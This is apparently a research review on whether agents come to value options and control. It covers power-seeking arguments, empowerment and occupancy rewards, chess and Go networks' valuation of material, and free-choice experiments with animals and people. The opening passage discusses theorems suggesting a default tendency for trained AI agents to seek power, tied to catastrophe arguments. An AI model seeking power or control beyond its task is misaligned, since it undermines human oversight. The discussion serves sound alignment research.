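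Tarsney responds to the 2024 version and to Gallow. He thinks both show that the existing arguments for power-seeking are inadequate, not that the claim is false, and he tries to supply a better argument. His framework drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. It keeps the random choice of goals, but he uses this to represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants. The theorems then describe a default tendency, so you should hesitate to be very confident, before using a new agent, that training has removed it. Thorstad's old lady example is less of a problem for this weaker claim, because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the larger argument about catastrophe, because such tendencies may be easy to train away.

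## What happens when an agent is rewarded directly for having options?

Designers can also give an agent a preference for options on purpose, by rewarding it directly for having options or control. As with an entropy bonus, more training won't remove this preference. These agents are a pure example of a general preference for options, because the options don't have to serve any other goal.

### Empowerment

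The best-known reward of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry about the state it observes afterwards:

E(s) = the largest I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A, starting in state s

Let A be a sequence of n actions and S′ what the agent's sensors show at the end. The mutual information between them, I(A; S′), is how much you learn about one from seeing the other, in bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, present it as a measure of being prepared. People often value being prepared too. For example, most would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

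If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can step in four directions or stay, and has two moves. In the open, its 25 possible sequences of moves lead to only 13 cells: its own, the four next to it and eight that are two steps away. Its empowerment there is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach 6 cells, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore leave the corner, even if both places were empty.

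Random outcomes reduce empowerment. If an agent can choose among three doors and always goes through the one it picks, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the wind blows it through a random door half the time, its empowerment drops to 0.33 bits, and if this happens every time, to 0.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues with a box in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, its empowerment was highest near the box, because different paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere. When it couldn't push the box, its empowerment was lower nearby because the box was in the way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the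 sensor as the part of the future that the agent seeks to control, so a designer who chooses the sensors is also specifying a loose goal.

Empowerment also depends on the number of moves considered. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it over five moves in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). With one move, only the walls next to the agent would affect its empowerment. With 100 moves, the agent could reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment would be 6.64 bits throughout the maze and it would have no reason to prefer one place to another.

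### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

An agent with five actions has about 9.8 million possible sequences of ten moves, so counting outcomes quickly becomes impractical. If outcomes are random, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with every sequence equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of the sequences whose outcomes stand out most from the average. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), this takes too much computation for a robot to do while it is moving.

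Positions and forces vary continuously, so there are no separate states to count. One approach assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the actions plus random noise. Suppose the agent controls a single quantity, and its actions have variance P while the noise has variance N. Its empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + P/N), which is 2 bits when P is 15 times N. With several quantities, empowerment is calculated by assigning more of the agent's limited strength to those with less noise.

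Agents that learn from experience can use a second network that guesses which action the agent has just taken. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the reward

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the action after seeing the states before and after it, and π is the probability that the agent would choose that action. Suppose an agent in a corner picks equally among four directions, two of which are blocked by walls. If it doesn't move, the network can only give each blocked direction a probability of ½, so the reward is 1 bit. The other two directions are unmistakable and earn 2 bits each, for an average of 1.5. The true empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the agent could choose among its three outcomes equally. This reward never exceeds empowerment on average, and it reaches it only if the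 network guesses as well as possible and the agent chooses its actions in the best proportions.

### Related rewards

A reward for reachability depends on how many states the agent could still reach. If outcomes are certain, the logarithm of that number is the agent's empowerment. If outcomes are random, that logarithm and the agent's empowerment can differ a lot, because an agent blown around by wind might end up in any of three rooms without being able to choose which.

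In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer drew on physics to propose that a "causal entropic force", which pushes a system towards states with the greatest variety of possible future paths, could produce behaviour that looks intelligent. Kiefer (2025) reports in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* that a generalised form of empowerment, in which the agent acts only at the first moment, corresponds to a controlled version of this idea. The original idea includes variety from any cause, including chance, whereas empowerment counts only the variety that the agent can select.

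A third reward is for occupying as many future paths as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that food and other rewards are only means of continuing to move. Their agent maximises

V(s) = the average of Σ γᵗ [α H(action) + β H(next state, given the action)]

where H is entropy, t counts the steps, and α and β set how much each kind of unpredictability counts. With β at zero, this is an entropy bonus without any other reward.

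The table compares these rewards for a single step by an agent with three doors, in bits, with α at 1.

| What happens when the agent picks a door | Empowerment | Logarithm of reachable rooms | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes through that door | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Half the time, it goes through a random door | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.84 |
| It always goes through a random door | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.17 |
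| Every door leads to the same cupboard | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In a world without randomness or duplicate doors, the four rewards are the same. When there is wind, an agent that seeks empowerment should look for shelter, while one that seeks occupancy with β = 1 should stay outside.

Agents that seek occupancy also avoid death, because a dead agent has only one action and so earns no further reward. With nine equally good moves and γ at 0.9, staying alive forever is worth ln 9 ÷ 0.1, or about 22. This preference for survival depends on the exact formula. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a version that subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions at each step, and find that it gives the agent no preference for places with more actions. In that version, with β at zero, a living agent that picks equally among nine moves earns ln 9 − ln 9 = 0 per step, the same as a dead one.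 Kiefer likewise argues that these agents' apparent survival instinct comes from a constraint hidden in how the model divides the world into actions and states.

### What the agents did

In the main experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent moved around four rooms with a small food source in each. It had nine possible actions and could store up to 100 units of energy. Each step used one unit, and the agent died when it ran out. An agent that sought occupancy, with β at zero, built up its reserves and visited all four rooms in runs of 50,000 steps. It also reached every cell unless the food provided very little energy. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to the food. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and an agent that moved at random died before exploring much.

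In a second world, a cat chased the agent around an obstacle near its food. The agent that sought occupancy lured the cat around the obstacle and then ate, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded for staying alive also lured the cat around the obstacle, but went clockwise about 90% of the time. In both worlds the comparison agent made enough random moves to live about as long, so the difference wasn't due to one agent being better at surviving.

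Agents that sought empowerment behaved in much less varied ways. With a horizon of five moves, they preferred the middle of a room, where they could reach many cells, and went to the food when their energy ran low. They moved between the two for the rest of the run. In a task with a pole on a cart, they kept the pole nearly upright because small pushes have the most varied effects there, while the agents that sought occupancy swung it from side to side.

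Empowerment can also lead an agent to change its surroundings. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), an agent driven only by empowerment built something like a staircase in a simulated world. Capdepuy and colleagues, whose work Salge and colleagues summarise, simulated several agents that each sought their own empowerment. Sometimes all of them ended up with a lot of it, but in other worlds one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost some.

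These experiments show which behaviour each reward favours, but they give less evidence about what training would produce. In the experiments with rooms, the cat and the pole, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated the behaviour of their occupancy agents numerically from a complete description of the world. They used approximation for a simulated four-legged robot. It covered more ground than a robot rewarded for surviving and stayed upright for about as long.

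### How these rewards go wrong

Agents that seek occupancy can be attracted to noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues changed one of the four rooms so that the agent moved at random there, whatever action it chose. The agent spent more time in that room as β increased. It spent less time there when it gave more weight to the future, because it couldn't reliably find food in the room.

An agent rewarded for empowerment isn't drawn to noise, but it can get stuck on anything it can control. Belikov's examples are a switch with many settings and a notebook. Suppose an agent has five moves. On an open grid it can reach 61 cells, for 5.93 bits. If it can instead write five letters from an alphabet of 26 and then read them, it can produce about 11.9 million different pages, for 23.5 bits. It has to write the letters at random, because a predictable page earns no reward. Two agents can do the same with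 messages if one sends random symbols and the other sends a predictable reply. With continuous actions and no noise, empowerment can be infinite. Even with noise, an agent can raise it without limit by making larger movements, unless the designer restricts them.

Belikov offers these cases as arguments and doesn't report experiments on them, though the shuttling between room and food is a mild example. As a remedy, he suggests an energy budget. If actions use energy and low energy makes the agent's movements unreliable, it has to leave the switch to find food, but it can still go back after every meal.

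### How this differs from learned value

An agent that seeks empowerment and one that has learned to value options will often behave alike. Both will avoid corners, pick up useful keys and stay alive. They differ when the actions that give the most control are not the ones that were rewarded in the past.

A lamp that an agent can set to any of 1,000 colours gives it almost 10 bits of empowerment, even if no colour has ever led to reward. An agent that learned what to value by being rewarded with bread has no reason to touch the lamp, unless lamps happened to be near bread in training.

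Suppose that a room has ten doors, but nine are painted on the wall. If the agent knows this, the painted doors add nothing to its empowerment. An agent that has learned to value rooms by their number of doors may still prefer this room, at least on its first visits. So may any agent that mistakes the painted doors for real ones.

An even more informative test is to train an agent where the rewards are in places with few options. Suppose the loaves are always at the ends of narrow alleys. An agent at the end of an alley can reach only 3 cells in two steps, counting staying put as a possible step, so it has 1.58 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.70 bits in an open square. If the loaves are removed after training, an agent that has learned value will still go into the alley at first, while an agent that seeks empowerment will stay in the square. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent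 seeking empowerment won't pursue a goal that leaves it with little empowerment.

Learned value and empowerment also respond differently to experience. Learned value falls if a reward doesn't come, but the lamp keeps providing empowerment as long as it works. You can test this by covering the agent's view of the lamp while leaving the controls connected. The agent then has no empowerment from the lamp, although its actions still change the colour.

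The distinction is less clear when the agent has been trained on an empowerment reward, because it usually also estimates future reward from features. If keys have increased its empowerment in most buildings, it may learn a positive weight on keys and collect them even in a building without locks. The leftover value it places on keys would come from control instead of loaves.

### Does exploring imply seeking control?

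Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that a sufficiently general agent will seek control even when it offers no advantage in reward. They base this on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI learns by predicting its own behaviour instead of planning exhaustively. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term for the gap between its policy and the optimal one, and derive, in essence,

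estimated empowerment = empowerment − policy gap

Learning closes the gap, so they conclude that learning maximises empowerment and that the agent will seek states with many options.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. Suppose the gap is 0.5 bits, and the agent is either in a sealed cell, where its empowerment is 0, or in an open square, where it is 3.70 bits. Closing the gap raises the estimate by 0.5 bits in both places, from −0.5 to 0 in the cell and from 3.20 to 3.70 in the square, so it gives the agent no reason to leave the cell. The equation maximises over ways of estimating empowerment, whereas seeking control would require maximising over the states the agent visits.

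The derivation also has a problem. Empowerment depends on how well you can infer the agent's actions from what happened afterwards, but Hayashi and Takahashi replace the probability of each action given what followed with the optimal policy, which depends only on what happened before each action. For a single action, this substitution makes empowerment zero in every state.

Their other result points the opposite way. They argue that the modified agent eventually earns as much reward as AIXI, so it would have to enter the sealed cell if the best reward were there. Their example of an agent that prefers a region with more control at equal reward assumes that the agent already seeks empowerment. They present no experiments and assume unlimited computing power.

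An agent has to stay alive and be able to move in order to explore, so curiosity gives it an instrumental reason to keep some control. But an agent locked in an observatory can learn a great deal about the stars without affecting them. A curious agent would also want to investigate a place it knows little about, while Salge and colleagues note that an agent seeking empowerment can be satisfied there if it has enough control.

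Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that control could explain where value comes from. Their agent has goals and constraints instead of rewards, and it chooses plans that maximise its chance of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint. It can measure a key's value as its empowerment with the key minus its empowerment without it.

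Suppose the agent stands by a wall in front of a locked door and can make two moves. It can reach 9 cells without the key and 11 with it, so the key is worth log₂ 11 − log₂ 9, or 0.29 bits. If the agent is three moves from the doorway, the key is worth nothing, because the agent can't get there in two moves. Ringstrom and Schrater solve this by treating the completion of a whole goal as one action, which gives the key value throughout the map in their example.

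If the agent learns that someone has bricked up the door, it stops valuing the key as soon as it recalculates, without making wasted trips first. This is an advantage over learned value, but the agent needs an accurate model of what it can reach, and searching through sequences of goals can take exponentially long. Ringstrom and Schrater describe how an agent could judge value this way, but they don't show that agents trained on ordinary rewards come to do so.

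## What do chess and Go networks learn about material and mobility?

A chess program that learns by playing itself gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike an agent rewarded for empowerment, it gets nothing for having many legal moves, or for capturing a queen. Yet in almost every kind of position, the player with more pieces (material, a resource) and more legal moves (mobility, a measure of options) wins more often. If agents learn to value whatever usually comes before reward, the program should learn to value material and mobility.

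Some chess positions are draws even though one side has many extra pieces. For positions with up to seven pieces, computers have worked out the result of perfect play and stored it in tables, so researchers can check a network's estimates. If the network rates one of these draws far above the true result, that suggests it still values the extra pieces even when they don't help it win. Material and mobility are hard to separate, though, because a strong piece is largely one with many moves. On an empty board, a knight has between 2 and 8 moves, a rook always has 14, and a queen has between 21 and 27.

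### What AlphaZero learned, and when

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became superhuman at all three. Its neural network takes in the board and gives a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the result. Before each move, a search uses both to explore possible continuations. The network is trained to predict the search's choices and the results of the self-play games, so v is an on-policy value, meaning it estimates the result given how AlphaZero actually plays, including its mistakes.

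McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in this network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each one for material, mobility, king safety and many other concepts. Most of the scores came from version 8 of Stockfish, a chess engine whose evaluation formula people had written by hand. They then trained probes to predict each score from the network's internal activity, layer by layer and at many points in training. To keep the probes from computing the concepts themselves, they allowed only weighted sums and penalised large weights. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict the scores from the raw board, and to predict random scores.

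Many concepts became easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, the probes explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer onwards. The number of pieces each player had was readable from the start because the board contains it, but the difference between the two players' material became readable only with training, and more so in deeper layers.

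McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts predict v. They fitted

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where each c is a concept's score, each w is a weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Material began to predict v at about 16,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats followed from about 32,000, while space, a measure of the territory a player controls, came late and had a low weight. When they used only the differences in numbers of pieces, the weights settled near the values in chess books after 128,000 steps. Those are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. These fits are still correlations, and they don't show what would happen to v if someone changed the network's internal record of mobility.

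The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions of the network without having seen these results. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The version at 32,000 steps evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on its king. By 128,000 steps, the network could accept pieces its predecessor sacrificed, survive the attack and win with the extra material.

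The network may have learned the value of material before mobility because it couldn't yet make good use of its options. McGrath and colleagues give a similar explanation for Kramnik's remark that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy. Early in training, the network rates nearly all moves as equally plausible, so the search can't look far ahead and misses advantages that take many moves to develop.

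The probes' worst errors suggest that how much the network values material depends on the position. McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score favoured White most strongly compared with Stockfish itself. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often for nothing. Stockfish's formula still counts the queen because its search handles the capture separately. The network's activity apparently already reflects that Black is about to lose it.

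### Piece values under different rules

A pawn would be worth more if the rules gave it more moves. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine altered versions of chess. They had each trained copy play 10,000 fast games against itself and fitted the same kind of formula to the results, using only the differences in piece counts. The table gives the piece values under six sets of rules, measured in pawns.

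| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

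When pawns can move sideways, a queen is worth 5.92 pawns instead of 9.5, although it moves as before, because the pawn has become more valuable relative to the other pieces. Accordingly, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns. But a piece's value doesn't simply follow from how many moves it has. Taking away the pawn's double step hardly changed the piece values, and making stalemate a win lowered the rook's value without changing how any piece moves.

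These values come from game results, not from the network's estimates. Each copy also learned under its own rules from the beginning, so the experiment shows that a piece's learned value depends on how useful it is when the agent trains under the new rules. A harder test would be to change the rules for a network trained on classical chess and see how long it kept rating a queen at 9.5 pawns.

In another variant, players could capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games, usually giving up a pawn to open a line for an attack. About 1% of these captures were of its own queen, and Tomašev and colleagues say that most of those were unnecessary and came in positions it was already winning. AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly, so giving up the queen in those positions did not affect its reward.

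An agent rewarded for holding a queen wouldn't give one away, but an agent that merely overrated queens might, because its estimate can't go above 1. Suppose each pawn's worth of material adds 0.2 inside the tanh formula. In a level position, an extra pawn raises the estimate by 0.197. With a lead of 30 pawns, giving away a queen lowers it by only 0.0005. The self-captures therefore rule out a preference for material that is equally strong in every position, but they don't show how the network values material when the result is in doubt.

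### What later programs showed

AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 are now outdated chess engines. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and the latest version, Stockfish 18, at 3692, a gap at which the original would probably win none of 100 games. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Stockfish relied on its handwritten formula until 2020, when version 12 made a small neural network its main evaluation. The network is fast enough to evaluate every position that Stockfish's search reaches.

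*Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes the same change in a smaller engine. The engine had used a table that gave each type of piece a fixed score on each square, so its valuation of material took little account of the rest of the board. Opponents regularly beat it with an opening trap in which they sacrificed four pawns for a mating attack. After a network of Stockfish's type replaced the table, the engine no longer fell for such traps, handled mobility and trapped pieces much better, and won 65% of its games against the old version. The account of its style is the developer's own impression, but the weakness would be expected in an evaluation that can't adjust a pawn's value for the attack that capturing it allows.

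Learned evaluations were already more flexible before AlphaZero. *DeepChess* (2017) reports a network that often preferred attacking chances to an extra pawn or two. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found a more elaborate concept in AlphaZero, which involves playing for space and position with less material. In the paper's example positions, AlphaZero improves its position on the king's side instead of winning back lost material, and in one of them it advances the pawns that protect its own king. A grandmaster who studied examples of the concept apparently didn't learn it.

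These findings make it unlikely that strong networks give material a fixed weight, as the coin agent did with coins. These networks have learned many of the conditions under which extra material matters less. Attacks on the king are a common condition, though, and any network that ignored them would lose many games.

### Territory and liberties in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is therefore much closer to the goal than material is in chess, where a player can be a queen ahead and still draw. Extra territory stops being useful only once the game is safely won.

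In Go, the nearest thing to mobility is a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. The opponent captures the group by filling them all. A group with ten liberties may still be doomed because it has nowhere to escape to, while a group with only two can be permanently safe if each is in its own enclosed space, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is trained much like AlphaZero and learns to estimate its chance of winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that it also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point, and that these extra predictions make training noticeably more efficient. The ownership of the 361 points shows where on the board the game was won, which the result alone does not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo doesn't use the ownership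 predictions to choose its moves. The network thus represents territory in detail without aiming for as much of it as possible. But because its designers trained it to predict ownership, KataGo doesn't show whether a network would form this representation by itself.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo's moves with those of a program that solves certain endgames exactly. In one set of 345 positions, each position had one move that improved the player's position more than any other. KataGo's strong network, without search, always chose a move that kept the best possible result, but it chose the most valuable move in only 72.8% of the positions. The size of the win seems to have little effect on which winning move it chooses.

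In some simple endgames, KataGo also tended to capture stones when another move was worth slightly more. This is the closest thing in these Go results to overrating a resource, and the small loss matters because the original puzzles are won by half a point. In matches against the solver from one set of positions, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of games. More search didn't reliably help, since the strong network's success rate rose and then fell as the search grew from 100 to 102,400 positions. Husna and Müller also cite programs trained specifically to exploit KataGo, which won more than 99% of games when KataGo used no search and more than 97% when it used some.

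### When extra material is useless

A fortress is a chess position in which the weaker side can't be dislodged, so the stronger side's extra pieces achieve nothing. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tests engines on a family of fortresses based on a puzzle by the mathematician Roger Penrose. In one of them, Black has two rooks and two pawns more than White, a lead of 12 points by the usual count. The position is still a draw because Black's pieces are stuck behind a wall of pawns or on squares of the wrong colour. An estimate based on material alone, again with 0.2 per pawn, would value the position at 0.98 for Black, but its true value is 0.

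Stockfish recognised one of the Penrose draws despite a large difference in material, but misjudged a closely related position with the same difference. A general rule for fortresses would probably have got both right, so it seems to have learned some particular cases instead.

AlphaZero-style networks can do better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) examines a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, built a fortress in a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Without search, a newer network gave the defender a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing. Its estimated value was therefore −0.19, compared with 0 under perfect play.

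Part of that 0.19 may not be an error. Only one move held the draw, and the network gave it a probability of 92.8%. A player who sampled moves from these probabilities would miss it about one time in fourteen, which lowers the on-policy value.

Search can make up for an overrated piece if it reaches a position where the truth is obvious, but not if the estimate steers it away from that position. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a puzzle in which Black is behind on material but can force checkmate through a sacrifice. Leela examined 60 million positions and didn't find the mate. Of those positions, 92.5% were in lines that began with a capture and only 7.4% were in lines that began with the winning check. Every position in the winning sequence looks bad for Black until the very end.

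Fortresses are difficult for search for a similar reason. Twenty moves later, the stronger side still has its extra pieces and the network still overrates them by about the same amount, so averaging over later positions doesn't correct the estimate.

### Endings with known results

The tables of solved endings allow tests on millions of positions. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela's moves in every nontrivial ending with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows how often Leela made mistakes in endings with a queen against a rook.

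| Positions examined by the search | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the network alone) | 0.153% | 2.01% |
| 400 | 0.0014% | 0.029% |
| 800 | 0.0004% | 0.014% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.001% |

Only 3.4% of these positions are draws, and the network alone made mistakes in them 13 times as often as in the wins. Haque and colleagues also found that it made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions share. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern for value estimates. AlphaZero, trained on a game small enough to list every position, gave poor estimates in positions it had rarely or never visited. Some of these estimates predicted a loss where the player could win, though in many such cases the network still chose the winning move.

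Mistaken moves are an indirect measure of how much a network overrates material, because an agent can overrate its extra pieces and still choose well. Neither side can ever win when a king and a bishop or knight face a lone king, so no move in these endings can be a mistake. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, therefore found none when they tested the two engines' networks, without search, on over 100,000 such positions. Haque (2021) left these endings out of an earlier thesis because they offered nothing interesting to analyse. They would be ideal for measuring how much a network still values an extra piece that can never be of use, but these studies don't report that value.

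A few figures measure the network's value estimates directly. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. On a scale where a draw should be 0 and a win 1, the network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the better of the winning moves at 0.85. The search chose the drawing move until it had examined about 12,000 positions. Haque and colleagues selected this position because it was unusual, so it shows how large an error can be but not how common such errors are.

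In *Leela endgame training?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Kappe describes a network trained only on endings. At first it rated drawn endings at about 2.5, presumably in pawns, which is close to a winning advantage. A player can claim a draw after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Kappe then started this count at a random number between 0 and 99 in 10% of the starting positions. The ratings of drawn endings fell to about 0.2. Games that start near the limit soon end in a draw, so the network presumably saw many more cases in which extra material did not lead to a win.

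In AlphaZero's ordinary training, resignations can hide the fact that a position is drawn. In four out of five training games, a player resigned if the network gave it an expected score of 5% or less. Suppose the network can distinguish a certain fortress from other positions but wrongly evaluates it as lost, although the defender would always hold the draw. The defender resigns in four games out of five and scores nothing, and in the fifth it plays on and scores half a point. Its average score is 10%, enough to raise the estimate above 5%. The defender then stops resigning, and the estimate can rise to the correct 50%. If players could resign in every game, the estimate would never improve, because no training game would reach the draw.

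These results look more like errors about rare positions than a general tendency to value material. The errors are concentrated where training data are scarce, and they shrink with more training. For example, in about 1.6 million positions with a queen against a rook, a network near the start of its training made 141,104 mistakes without search, and a fully trained one made 4,011. A network that valued material regardless of context would keep overvaluing it even after ample training on positions where it is useless. Of these studies, Kappe's came closest to providing such training, and its network lost more than nine tenths of its overestimate. The remaining 0.2 could reflect some general value placed on material, or a fair allowance for opponents who sometimes fail to hold a draw.

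## Do animals and people want choice and control for their own sake?

Animals and people have more reason than chess networks to develop a general liking for options, because they learn in many situations and need different things at different times, while a chess network learns a single game with a fixed reward. Psychologists have looked for such a liking since at least 1970, when Voss and Homzie found that rats preferred a maze path with a choice of routes to a direct one, although both led to the same outcome.

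### Choosing whether to choose

Most later experiments have two stages. The subject first picks between two situations. In the free-choice situation, it can then choose between several actions that bring reward. In the forced-choice situation, only one action does. Both situations give the same reward, so a subject that keeps picking free choice must like the choosing itself or something that comes with it.

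In the pigeon version, the bird first pecks at two white keys. Each key leads to its own second stage, but only at unpredictable times, so the bird does well to peck both. The share of pecks each key gets measures how much the bird prefers the second stage it leads to.

An animal that prefers having more options might only like the extra colours and things to look at that usually come with them. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, controlled for this by giving the free-choice and forced-choice situations the same number of keys, the same two colours and the same amount of information. Free choice had three green keys and one red key, and forced choice had one green key and three red ones. Green keys gave food after a fixed time and red keys never did. The pigeons consistently preferred free choice.

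An option can make a situation more appealing even if the animal never uses it. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, compare this to a diner who always orders seafood but slightly prefers a restaurant that also serves meat. They first taught five pigeons that a green key gave food after 20 seconds, a yellow key gave food after 40 seconds, and a red key, which had given food earlier, no longer did. The birds then chose between a situation with green and yellow keys and one with green and red keys. Each visit ended with the first food, which always came from the green key. The birds hardly touched the other keys, and one bird never did, but their preferences still shifted towards the situation with the yellow key. Ten of the twelve shifts in preference between conditions went in the expected direction.

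The effect was small. A bird typically gave about 52.5% of its first-stage pecks to the free-choice side, roughly what it might do if that side gave 52.5 meals an hour and the other 47.5. One bird's preference faded and another's became too variable to interpret. The researchers left two birds from pilot versions out of the main results.

Pigeons sometimes avoid choice. Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981), in *Escape from Freedom*, gave pigeons two situations. One offered a choice between a small portion of food at once and 4 seconds of access to food after a delay, and the other offered only the delayed food. When the immediate portion was cut to a quarter of a second of access, the pigeons began to pick the delayed food even when they had the choice, but they still strongly preferred the situation without the choice.

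An agent that estimates on-policy value could do the same if it sometimes chose the small portion. Choosing it one time in ten would reduce the agent's average from 4 seconds of food to about 3.6. But Hayes and colleagues report that neither differences in the amount of food obtained nor a dislike of situations with several keys accounted for the effect. They conclude that the appeal of choice depends on the kind of choice. A flat bonus for every extra option can't explain both this result and the one with the yellow key.

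### Monkeys and the order of their tasks

Suzuki reported in 1999 that long-tailed macaques chose to have a free choice more often when it included more of the options they preferred, which could be ordinary reward-seeking. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) reviews a stricter test, in which monkeys had to complete four computer tasks and could either choose the order or let the computer set it. In some tests the computer copied the order the monkey had last chosen, so the monkey lost only the chance to choose by letting the computer decide.

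Englund and Cronin write that the monkeys still preferred to choose, but the detailed results are less clear. In the first comparison with a copied order, six capuchins picked free choice 53.5% of the time and five rhesus monkeys 51.9%, and no individual differed reliably from chance. When the computer used a random order, roughly half of the monkeys came to prefer choosing, but only in tests that kept the same icons for about 500 rounds. A random order gives a monkey a practical reason to choose, because it may like some orders better than others.

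### What people give up in order to choose

The evidence from people is stronger. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) had volunteers pick between a free side, where they chose one of two abstract pictures, and a forced side, where the computer chose for them. Each picture had a fixed chance of producing a reward, a large euro symbol. Everyone first practised both sides equally often. The table combines two experiments, the first with 58 people and the second with 36.

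| Experiment | Chance of reward, free side (better and worse picture) | Chance of reward, forced side | Share of picks for the free side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% and 50% | 50% | 65% |
| First | 75% and 25% | 75% | 62% |
| First | 100% and 0% | 100% | 66% |
| Second | 75% and 25% | 75% | 68% |
| Second | 75% and 25% | 85% | 49% |
| Second | 75% and 25% | 95% | 39% |

People preferred the free side even when choosing could only lower their chance of a reward. In the third row, the forced side always gave a reward, while the free side gave one 98.9% of the time because people occasionally picked the wrong picture. Munuera and colleagues estimate that people became indifferent when the forced side gave a reward 88% of the time, which is 17% more often than the better picture on the free side. Even when the forced side gave a reward 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 people picked the free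 side at least once.

The sacrifice was partly symbolic, however, because everyone received 40 euros. The experimenters had said that 10 of these depended on performing every trial correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that a large enough payment for each success would remove the preference in most people.

The averages also combine two kinds of people. About 28% of the first group behaved as if they gave weight to the worse picture on the free side, even though they rarely or never chose it. Suppose such a person values the free side at four fifths of the better picture plus one fifth of the worse one, and that choosing adds a bonus of 0.13 rewards. The free side is then worth 0.63 against 0.50 in the first row, 0.78 against 0.75 in the second and 0.93 against 1 in the third. This person likes choice when a mistake can't reduce the reward and avoids it when a mistake would lose a lot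 of reward, much like the Sarsa agent that keeps away from the cliff.

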